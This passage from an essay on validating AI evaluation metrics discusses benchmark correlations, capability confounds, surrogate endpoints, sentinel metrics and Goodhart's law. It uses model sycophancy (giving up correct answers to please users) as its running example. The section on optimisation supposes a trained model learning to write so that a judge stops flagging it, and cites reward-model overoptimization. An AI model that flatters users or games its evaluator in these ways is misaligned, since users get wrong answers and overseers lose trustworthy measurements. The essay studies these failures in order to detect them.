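Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using results from 53 models in 31 families. The benchmarks weren't designed to fill a matrix, so many combinations of target and method were missing. The researchers instead labelled each benchmark with a target, based on the paper that introduced it, and compared pairs of benchmarks that share a label with pairs that don't. The labels are broad. For example, "safety detection" covers both a benchmark whose paper describes its target as "safety discrimination capabilities" and one whose paper calls it a "content safety dataset".

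The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, the rankings disagreed with those in HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results, suggesting that scores may have depended on whether a model used the expected answer format. This comparison is weak evidence because only three models appeared in both datasets. For each pair of the 48 remaining benchmarks, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole model families, to account for the similarity of related models.

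They also analysed answers to individual questions, where these were simply right or wrong. Their statistical model, from a field called item response theory, gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The researchers fitted the statistical model twice to each pair of benchmarks, once giving each language model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict the fifth of the answers they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely improve the AUC, one ability describes the results on both benchmarks about as well as two.

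| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Capability, same target | 0.012 |
| Safety, same target | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same stated target often disagreed. Correlations between pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks varied widely, and many were near or below zero. The gain in AUC was larger for safety benchmarks than for capability ones. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad, because the benchmarks' developers may have defined the target differently or the target may have several parts. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is little reason to expect a good score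 on another.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because their rankings of models agreed about as well between benchmarks with different targets as between benchmarks with the same target, except for summarisation. The item-level results for knowledge and reasoning are similar. Modelling a separate ability for each benchmark helps no more when one tests knowledge and the other reasoning than when both test reasoning. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind.

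Refusal and over-refusal were much easier to tell apart. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. A single trait, caution, could produce this pattern by raising the first score and lowering the second. The item-level model can't represent such a trait unless the researchers reverse one of the scores first, as they did when comparing privacy and unsafe behaviour with capability. So the gain of 0.062 is evidence of two separate traits only if they reversed a score here too.

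### Shared formats and misplaced benchmarks

Desai and colleagues also tested whether shared methods make benchmark scores correlate. For bias benchmarks, a gender bias score correlated more strongly with the same benchmark's racial bias score than with another benchmark's gender bias score.

They then predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a target and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared target. When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used a judge, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for a shared target fell to −0.058, so sharing a target no longer predicted a higher correlation.

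The size of the format effect is uncertain because a regression can't fully separate format from target. The two overlap, since refusals usually take a judge to recognise, whereas a program can check the answers to most reasoning questions. But an evaluator who compares the sycophancy judge with another judge-scored benchmark should expect some agreement from the shared format alone.

The study also examined benchmarks that might be mislabelled. Its relabelling statistic takes a benchmark's average correlation, ignoring sign, with benchmarks of the suspected target and subtracts its average correlation with other benchmarks of the stated target. A positive result means the benchmark is closer to the suspected target.

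The main example is BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of bias or poor reasoning. The statistic for BBQ-accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

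DecodingTrust-Fair compares models' predictions across groups of people. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender and education. Scores on the benchmark correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), possibly because models with more knowledge of real inequality predict larger gaps. The evidence is weaker than for BBQ because the researchers took the hypothesis about DecodingTrust-Fair from the same correlations they used to test it, whereas an earlier study had suggested the hypothesis about BBQ.

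The results supported OR-Bench's label as a benchmark of over-refusal. Its statistics against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so it was far closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to benchmarks of those abilities.

A positive statistic can have causes other than a flaw in the benchmark. Bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another, so a bias benchmark that requires some skill could look misplaced because the others have little in common. Desai and colleagues also warn that many targets are vaguely defined, and that the item-level model assumes each benchmark measures one ability. That assumption fails for composites such as the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not occur together. Still, the findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

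The study's main limitation is that it did not remove the effect of general capability. If more capable models score higher on nearly every benchmark, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will rank models similarly even if the two skills are distinct. BBQ-accuracy could also correlate with reasoning only because both improve with capability. The researchers suggest removing the main dimension of the benchmark correlations in future work.

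### General capability as a rival explanation

Two years earlier, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. They used this combination, which captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models, as a capability score. After adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

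| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (knowledge of moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions that the passage settles | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions that the passage leaves open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The negative figure for sycophancy means more capable models were more sycophantic. That result comes from models released by 2024, so it may not hold for current ones.

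The two figures for BBQ suggest another reason for its closeness to reasoning benchmarks. For some BBQ questions, the passage settles the answer, so a model needs only to read carefully. BBQ includes these questions for comparison with open ones, such as the gym example. An overall accuracy that combines both kinds may follow capability mainly because of the settled questions. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and may have scored the open questions differently.

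Kearns used model size, measured by parameter count, to remove some of the influence of capability. Size has the advantage of not being a test score itself. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language questions. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each task's scores from model size and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores, which lowered the average to 0.48. Models that did well for their size on one task still tended to do well for their size on others, so size explains only part of the agreement. The sample is less informative than the number of models suggests, because many models on public leaderboards are near-copies. An earlier study that Kearns reviews started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591,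 partly to remove redundant ones.

The thesis then adds size to a factor analysis, which explains many scores with a few hidden abilities. An ordinary factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of the abilities plus a task-specific error. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences the abilities, and a transformation of the scores allows for the S-shaped relationship. The largest factor in the ordinary model explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

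Kearns presents this as removing a dominant factor that stood in for size. But a version that transformed the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to be responsible rather than the adjustment for size. The structured model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.64).

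### Creativity tests with capability removed

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether short tests of human creativity predict how well language models do creative work. In the Divergent Association Task, a model names ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance between the words' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In the Remote Associates Test, the model finds a word that goes with three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water". A third test, PACE, scores chains of free associations.

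The researchers collected scores from 55 models and compared them with results on seven benchmarks. They calculated ordinary correlations, then semi-partial correlations that remove general capability from the benchmark. Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. To calculate a semi-partial correlation, researchers predict each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtract the prediction, and correlate the creativity test with what remains. With a single measure of capability, this is equivalent to

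semi-partial correlation = (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *R*²),

where *v* is the correlation between the test and the benchmark, *a* is the correlation between the test and capability, and *R* is the correlation between the benchmark and capability.

For example, the judge's and the program's sycophancy scores correlate at 0.60 in the invented matrix. Suppose capability correlates at −0.50 with the judge's scores and −0.60 with the program's, so more capable models appear less sycophantic. The semi-partial correlation is then (0.60 − 0.30)/0.80, or about 0.38.

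The table gives the ordinary correlation and then the semi-partial correlation for three creative writing benchmarks. All the ordinary correlations are statistically significant, and an asterisk marks the semi-partial correlations that are also significant.

| Test | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.49 → 0.39* | 0.76 → 0.53* | 0.61 → 0.68* |
| PACE | 0.71 → 0.41* | 0.71 → 0.30 | 0.76 → 0.52* |
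| Remote Associates Test | 0.62 → 0.15 | 0.44 → 0.08 | 0.51 → 0.28 |

The Remote Associates Test loses significance on all three, and Schapiro and colleagues conclude that it effectively measures general capability. This is plausible, but the samples are small. With about 20 models, as on the Mazur benchmark, a semi-partial correlation of 0.28 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so the test might still predict something that MMLU-Pro doesn't.

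The Divergent Association Task does best, although its success depends partly on which embedding models are used to score it. The figures above are averages over three models. With GloVe alone, which researchers normally use for this test, the semi-partial correlation is significant only on the Mazur benchmark.

The same test failed to predict the diversity of models' answers to open-ended questions, even though it requires models to list words that are as different as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of 40 responses at the lowest temperature tested. It could produce a varied list, but its lists were similar to one another.

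A simple algorithm can also get a very high score on the Divergent Association Task. The algorithm starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun least similar on average to those already chosen. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. The comparison with people is approximate, because their scores used only GloVe while the others averaged three embedding models. The algorithm only maximises the distance between words, so a high score doesn't require any ability to write a story. The correlation with creative writing among current models could disappear if developers trained models to do well on the test.

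### The limit on a semi-partial correlation

Schapiro and colleagues prove that the semi-partial correlation can't exceed

*v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²).

The proof uses the fact that the three correlations among three variables constrain one another. If a test and capability both correlate strongly with a benchmark, they must also correlate with each other to some extent. Given *v* and *R*, the correlation *a* must lie within √((1 − *R*²)(1 − *v*²)) of *vR*. Putting the lowest possible value of *a* into the formula for the semi-partial correlation gives the limit.

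On Chatbot Arena, creative-writing scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at *R* = 0.87. A test that correlates perfectly with the benchmark (*v* = 1) therefore has a semi-partial correlation of at most √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. This limit applies even to a second copy of the benchmark's own scores, because those scores still contain capability.

This cap applies only to a perfectly correlated test. At *v* = 0.71, the figure for PACE, the limit is about 0.96, so it doesn't explain why the observed value is 0.41. The limit reaches 1 when *v* is about 0.49. A test that captured everything in the benchmark except capability would have an ordinary correlation of only 0.49 with it, so choosing tests by ordinary correlation could rule out the one that best isolates the non-capability part of the benchmark.

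The cap also depends on the statistic. A partial correlation removes capability from both the test and the benchmark, and it would be 1 for a second copy of the benchmark. Evaluators should therefore say whether they calculated a partial or a semi-partial correlation, and shouldn't read a semi-partial correlation of 0.49 as a sign that the test misses half of the target.

### Can removing capability remove part of the target?

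Whether to control for capability depends on why it correlates with the metric. Weaker models more often change their minds for good reason, and the sycophancy judge wrongly flags some of these changes as sycophantic. Across many models, this error would make the judge's scores correlate with capability even if sycophancy did not. Controlling for capability would then make the scores more accurate.

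But a model that answers questions about capitals accurately may also be harder to talk out of a correct answer. In that case capability reduces sycophancy, and removing the effect of capability would discard a real difference between models. The correlations could be the same in both cases, so a semi-partial correlation can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires evidence from raters' labels or from experiments.

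For some targets, capability is part of the definition. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous biological knowledge rises steeply with general capability (the −0.88 in the table). Removing capability from those scores would show which models know more than expected for their level, but it would hide the fact that the most capable models know the most. Creative writing is less clear-cut, because a good story takes some command of language and knowledge of the world. As with Cronbach and Meehl's example of creativity and arithmetic, whoever defines the target has to decide whether those skills belong to it.

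Whether to adjust for capability also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model for a tutoring service wants to know how often it gives in, whatever the reason, and should use the unadjusted rate once the errors in that rate have been limited. A developer who claims that a new training method reduces sycophancy needs to show that the method did more than make the model more capable. Comparing models of similar capability is more informative for testing that claim, and a semi-partial correlation is more informative for choosing between metrics.

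Adjusting for capability is also only as good as the measure of capability used. MMLU-Pro is a single exam, so the adjusted scores still reflect any ability it doesn't test. Model size doesn't capture differences in training between models of the same size. Evaluators who adjust for capability should report the correlations before and after the adjustment and name the measure they used.

Changing the metric is often better than adjusting its scores afterwards. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers tend to drop such adjustments in later work, and they recommend benchmarks that limit the influence of capability by design. Their example is calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language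 models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

The definition of sycophancy used here already excludes lack of knowledge similarly, by counting only exchanges in which the model's first answer was correct. The judge undermines this by flagging warranted changes of mind as sycophantic. Reducing those false positives would remove the unwanted influence of capability while still measuring any real tendency of more capable models to keep correct answers.

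## Telling a metric that tracks its target from one that only correlates with it

The comparisons in the previous section used models as their developers had released them, so they can show whether a metric ranks existing models in the right order. They don't show how the metric would respond to a change in a model, which developers need to know when they use the metric to decide what to change. A metric tracks its target if it changes because the target changes and stays the same when only other things change, and a metric can correlate well with its target without doing either.

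### Two metrics with the same correlation

To keep the signs positive, let the target *T* be steadiness, the opposite of sycophancy: how reliably a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects without evidence. Let *G* be general capability. Across a large set of invented models, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. An evaluator can choose between two metrics:

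A = *G* + noise with variance 0.10

B = *T* + noise with variance 0.72

The noise is random error, unrelated to anything else. The variance of A is therefore 1.10 and that of B is 1.72, which gives

correlation of A with *T* = 0.8/√1.10 = 0.76

correlation of B with *T* = 1/√1.72 = 0.76.

Metric A measures only capability, yet it agrees with steadiness exactly as well as metric B does. A also looks like the better metric, because two runs of A agree more closely than two runs of B.

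| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with *T* | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlation between two runs of the metric | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Average change when *T* rises by 1 and *G* stays fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Average change when *G* rises by 1 and *T* stays fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-partial correlation with *T*, removing *G* | 0 | 0.46 |
| The same, removing an exam score that measures *G* imperfectly | 0.22 | 0.53 |
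| The same, removing a variable unrelated to *T* and *G* | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with *T* among equally capable models | 0 | 0.58 |

The third and fourth rows separate the metrics completely. If a developer makes a model steadier without making it more capable, B rises but A stays the same. B is noisy, though, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily miss a one-unit rise. To detect it, the evaluator would need about a dozen models, or repeated runs on fewer.

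The semi-partial correlation also distinguishes A from B, without changing a model. Removing capability from steadiness leaves *T* − 0.8*G*, which has a variance of 0.36. A is uncorrelated with this remainder. B has a covariance of 0.36 with it, so B's semi-partial correlation is 0.36/(√1.72 × √0.36), or 0.46.

This only works if the evaluator has measured the right third variable accurately. Suppose the measure of capability is an exam score equal to *G* plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A's semi-partial correlation is then 0.22, and with enough models the evaluator would wrongly conclude that A captures some steadiness beyond capability. If the evaluator doesn't suspect capability and controls for something irrelevant instead, the metrics again look equally good.

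### Prediction, networks and causes

For some purposes, A is as good as B. Suppose a company wants the steadiest of 100 released models and picks the one with the highest score. If all the variables are normally distributed, the winner's expected steadiness is about 1.9 standard deviations above average, whichever metric the company uses. On a predictive view of validity, a metric only has to predict its target. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as a test with blocks predicts something he cares about.

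But retraining can break the correlation that the prediction relies on. If a developer raises A by teaching a model more facts, the model's steadiness may not change.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a test should fit a network of relations as well as predict an outcome. In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition would not explain this pattern, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

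A network can rule out metric A only if it contains a prediction on which steadiness and capability differ. Correlations with exam results, coding benchmarks and users' ratings might all be as expected whether the metric measures steadiness or capability. The earlier prediction that telling a model to agree with its users should make it abandon more correct answers is much more useful, because the instruction needn't make the model less capable. In *The Nomological Network*, Trochim complains that the idea gives researchers no practical method for assessing validity. This is fair, since the idea doesn't specify which relations an evaluator should test first.

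*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) takes a simpler, causal view. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. Metric A fails this definition no matter how well it correlates with steadiness. The paper concludes that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score, not how the attribute relates to other attributes.

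Their definition requires only that the target have some effect on the metric, which is not enough for tracking. A metric equal to *G* + 0.1*T* would meet it because steadiness (*T*) affects the score, even though capability (*G*) has ten times the effect. The sycophancy judge also meets it, even though apologies affect its scores. An evaluator therefore has to find out how strongly the target affects the metric and what else affects it, as the response table showed for individual exchanges.

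The three views disagree less in practice than in theory. A successful intervention on the target is evidence of causation and also confirms a prediction from a network. Prediction is often enough for choosing among released models, but using a metric to guide training or to claim that training worked requires causal evidence.

### What it means to track

The philosopher Robert Nozick used "tracking" to distinguish knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. If you look at a stopped clock at a moment when it shows the right time, your belief about the time is true, but you would have believed the same thing if you had looked an hour later. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick says that a person knows something only if their belief is true and also meets two conditions. They wouldn't hold the belief if it were false, and they would still hold it if circumstances were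 slightly different and it were still true. Philosophers call the first condition "sensitivity", which is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity, the share of sycophantic replies it flags.

Nozick also requires the method of forming the belief to stay the same. For a judge, that means keeping the model and prompt fixed while the exchange changes.

The pairs in the response table come close to testing both conditions. The judge flagged 80 of the 100 sycophantic exchanges and 30 of their twins, in which the user was right. Its label differed within 54 pairs, so it flagged both versions in 28 pairs and only the sycophantic version in 52. All 80 flags on the sycophantic exchanges were correct, but the judge would have raised 28 of them even if the user had been right.

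Removing an apology tests the other condition, since a sycophantic exchange is still sycophantic without one. The judge flagged 84 of the sycophantic exchanges when they contained an apology and 64 when they didn't, so at least 20 of the 84 correct flags depended on the apology. These comparisons show how many labels would respond properly to a change in the exchange, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure because they only count correct labels.

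The same idea applies to whole models. A judge's reported rate tracks sycophancy if it would be lower if the model gave in less often, but about the same if the model only wrote longer replies. A developer can approximate this comparison by training two copies of a model differently and comparing their rates.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with correlated measures that mislead. A trial that waits for patients to die or have heart attacks can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

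In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate should let researchers test whether a treatment affects the real outcome by testing whether it affects the surrogate. Statisticians usually break this down into four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the real outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the real outcome.
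4. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

With *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome, the fourth criterion is

P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the third condition. The fourth is the hardest to meet because the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

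The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known example of a surrogate measure that correlated with its target but did not track it. Doctors knew that patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the irregular beats. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 on 1,498 patients who received encainide, flecainide or a placebo. The drugs had already suppressed these patients' irregular beats in an opening phase, so the treatment worked as judged by the surrogate measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

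Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed such failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) and described several causes. The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. The disease may affect the outcome through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. Or the treatment may affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease, as when a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats also causes fatal ones.

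The parallel with AI metrics needs one correction. A surrogate usually lies between the treatment and the outcome, whereas a metric should come after the target: training changes the model's behaviour, and the behaviour changes the judge's labels. The condition an evaluator needs is therefore Prentice's with the outcome and the surrogate exchanged,

P(*S* | *Y*, *Z*) = P(*S* | *Y*),

where *S* is now the judge's label, *Y* is whether the reply is sycophantic and *Z* is the training. In words, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after training.

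Suppose training lowers the true rate of sycophancy from 5% to 0.5% and leaves the judge's error rates unchanged. The reported rate falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, so it tracks the true rate, though imperfectly. But the share of flags that are correct falls from 51% to 9%. Because a flag is weaker evidence of sycophancy after training, the metric fails Prentice's original criterion. A metric with errors can therefore be usable for measuring the effect of training without meeting the standard for a surrogate endpoint.

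If training only stopped a model from apologising, the reported rate would fall from 8.6% to 5.2%, as in the earlier comparison of two models. This would violate the evaluator's condition, because the training would change the judge's verdicts without changing the target.

### Changing the model on purpose

Psychologists can rarely raise someone's intelligence or anxiety by a chosen amount to see whether their test score rises too. Such experiments are much easier with AI models. An evaluator can use a system prompt to tell the model to defer to users or to maintain its position, and a developer can also fine-tune a copy on conversations in which the assistant gives in. Raters then label a sample of replies from each version, because a model told to be sycophantic may not comply.

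The same approach can show whether the metric stays the same when something other than its target changes. The edited pairs described earlier test this for single exchanges, but a trained or prompted model may combine features in ways that no editor thought of. The most informative design tests every combination of the two kinds of change. In this invented experiment, the evaluator makes four versions of a model, and raters confirm how often each gives in. The mix of other replies and the judge's response to apologies are the same as before.

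| True rate of sycophancy | Reported rate, model never apologises | Reported rate, model always apologises |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 17.6% | 24.5% |

The judge's rate rises with the true rate in both columns, so the judge is responding to more than apologies. But its rate rises by only 12 points in one column and 16 in the other, while the true rate rises by 20 in both. An evaluator who compared only the top-right and bottom-left versions would see a 9-point rise and badly underestimate the increase in sycophancy.

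Testing the process inside the judge is closer to what Borsboom and colleagues recommend. If the judge receives an answer key, the evaluator can replace Canberra with Sydney in the key and rerun the same exchanges. A judge that relies on the key should reverse its labels for exchanges in which the answer changes. If it doesn't, it may not be checking the facts at all, or it may be using its own knowledge of geography, which will fail on questions it can't answer.

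Published studies of models contain natural experiments more often than planned ones. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. On the Divergent Association Task, in which a model lists ten unrelated nouns, instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4. But the average number of distinct words a model used over 40 responses fell from 296 to 97.

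The metric moved in the wrong direction if its target is the variety of a model's output over many attempts, but the result isn't evidence against it if the target is the ability to produce one varied list. The comparison also involves differences other than creativity, because the base models received the task as a text to complete and may have been worse at following its rules. Still, it reveals a difference that comparisons among instruction-tuned models could easily miss.

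Interventions would also help test suspicious correlations, such as the one Desai and colleagues found between BBQ-accuracy and reasoning benchmarks. Improving a model's reasoning without changing its bias, as judged by other evidence, would show whether its BBQ-accuracy depends on reasoning.

### Testing in a new population of models

An evaluator who can't retrain models can look for a set of models in which the target and the suspected confounder don't vary together. In the worked case, that could be a set of equally capable models. Among those models, A's correlation with steadiness drops to zero, while B's drops from 0.76 to 0.58.

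B's correlation drops even though B has not become worse, because equally capable models differ less in steadiness and the same noise hides more of the difference. A lower correlation in a new population is therefore weak evidence that a metric doesn't track its target. The slope, meaning how much the metric rises on average for each unit of *T*, is more informative. B's slope is 1 in both sets of models. A's slope is 0.8 in the full set, because steadier models tend to be more capable, but zero among equally capable models. Estimating the slope requires good reference values for the target, since errors in those values flatten it.

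*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses earlier findings that the scores of leading automatic metrics correlated with human scores as highly as 0.9 across a large group of machine translation systems. Among only the four best systems, some of the correlations were negative. The paper examines how far a few outlying systems had inflated the original figures, since a metric can get a high correlation by scoring one terrible system far below the rest. The negative correlations also need caution, because with only four systems, chance alone can produce one even when the true correlation is 0.9.

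But the high figure was the wrong one for choosing between two leading systems. Similarly, if evaluators have validated a sycophancy metric on a mix of old and new models, they should check it on models that are close to one another before using it to compare the latest ones.

### Metrics that can't see the target

Another way to expose a shortcut is to build a metric that has nothing else to rely on. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, did this for the annual competition in which the organisers of WMT, a machine translation conference, rank translation metrics by their agreement with human scores. They trained three "sentinel metrics" on human scores from 2017 to 2022, withholding information that a judge of translation needs:

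- One saw only the translation, so it could assess fluency but not whether the meaning was right.
- One saw only the source text, and never the translation it was scoring.
- One saw only a reference translation written by a person.

All three should rank near the bottom in a fair competition. But on Chinese-to-English translation, when the ranking pooled translations of different source texts, the source-only metric came fourth (metrics too close to separate statistically share a rank). It beat COMET and BLEURT-20, two strong metrics that use the translation, as well as GEMBA-MQM, which is based on GPT-4.

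This is probably because some texts are harder to translate than others. If texts with many names tend to get worse translations, a metric can do well by giving them low scores. It would be predicting how well such texts are translated on average, without assessing any particular translation.

Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only translations of the same source text. The source-only metric then inevitably fell to the bottom, because it gives every translation of a text the same score. The other changes in rank are more informative. GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on human quality scores, rose from seventh to first. The translation-only metric fell from third to eleventh, level with BLEU, an older metric that counts overlapping words.

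These results show that the competition could not distinguish a metric that used the same shortcuts from one that didn't, though they don't prove that the leading trained metrics used them. Researchers have since adopted sentinels. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that the 2024 competition included all three, and uses them to compare four ways of scoring metrics. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th under three of the scoring methods but 13th under the fourth. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) lists sentinels among current work on checking translation metrics.

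An evaluator can build a sentinel for the sycophancy judge by replacing the city names with neutral labels, which show that the model switched cities but not which city is the capital. If this masked judge flagged every change of answer, it would flag all 50 sycophantic replies in the sample of 1,000, all 100 warranted changes of answer, and none of the 850 plain cases.

| | Original judge | Masked judge |
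|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 1,000 replies | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity, 1,000 replies | 96% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy, 1,000 replies | 88% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy, 100 exchanges and their twins | 75% | 50% |

On the original sample, the masked judge, which can't know whether the user was right, has a higher balanced accuracy than a judge that can, so an evaluator who chose by that figure would pick the wrong one. Adding the twins to the sample corrects this, because each sycophantic exchange looks the same as its twin once the names are removed, and the masked judge can't tell them apart. Running a sentinel like this before collecting thousands of labels takes little effort and shows whether the sample can distinguish a good judge from a blind one.

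### After someone optimises the metric

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now applies to any measure that becomes less useful when people try to improve their results on it.

In the worked case, training models to score well on A will raise capability but may not raise steadiness. B looks safe only because its noise is random. Suppose most of the 0.72 comes instead from a confident writing style that happens to be unrelated to steadiness among current models. The correlation with *T* is still 0.76, and B still rises when steadiness rises. But a developer who trains against B can now raise it by making the model sound more confident, which may be easier than making it steadier. To stay valid under optimisation, a metric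 must therefore track its target and also be unaffected by anything else that training could change more easily.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the imitation's score kept improving, while the large model's score rose and then fell. A metric that passes every test before training can therefore fail once a model is optimised against it, and a small amount of optimisation may not reveal the problem. The greedy algorithm in the previous section, which beat both people and models on a creativity test, is an extreme case of optimising a score directly.

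An evaluator should have raters label new replies after each substantial round of training, including some that the judge did not flag. A second metric that the developer has never trained against also helps, especially one that works differently, such as the program that checks cities against an answer key. If the judge shows steady improvement and the program shows none, the evaluator should read the replies on which they differ.

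A reported rate below the judge's false positive rate is another warning sign. With a specificity of 96%, the judge will flag about 4% of replies even from a model that is never sycophantic. If the reported rate drops to 2% after training, the specificity must have changed. This may be harmless. For example, the model may now make fewer mistakes and so have fewer warranted changes of mind for the judge to flag by mistake. But the model may also have learned to write in a way the judge doesn't flag.

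### Objections to the idea of tracking

Every instrument tracks its target only over some range. A mercury thermometer measures temperature, but only above about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Nozick's account similarly requires someone to decide which alternative circumstances are close enough to matter. An evaluator should therefore state the conditions under which the metric has passed its tests, such as short English exchanges about settled facts, with models prompted to give in 5% to 25% of the time. A predictive correlation also has a limited range, but causal evidence helps to predict where the range ends. For example, an evaluator who knows that the judge responds to apologies can expect errors on a model that apologizes unusually often or unusually rarely.

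A harder objection is that interventions rarely change only one thing. Telling a model to agree with its users will probably make it more apologetic and less confident as well as more sycophantic, and fine-tuning can change behaviour that the developer never examined. If the judge's rate then rises, any of these changes could be responsible. Crossing the interventions, as in the table of four models, deals with side effects that the evaluator knows about. For unknown ones, the best approach is to change the target in several unrelated ways. If prompting, fine-tuning and a change in the training data all change the judge's rate by about the same amount for each point of change in the raters' labels, a side effect would have to accompany all three to explain the result. That could still happen, since sycophancy and apologies may go together however a model acquires them.

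The causal view also assumes that the attribute being measured exists. Hathcoat, in the journal *Practical Assessment, Research & Evaluation*, separates the question of whether scores reflect differences in a real attribute from the question of how anyone could know. There is little doubt that the narrow target in this example exists, since the model either stopped giving Canberra as its answer or didn't. But sycophancy as a general disposition may not exist, as discussed earlier. If it doesn't, then on the causal view no metric of it could be valid, however useful its scores were.

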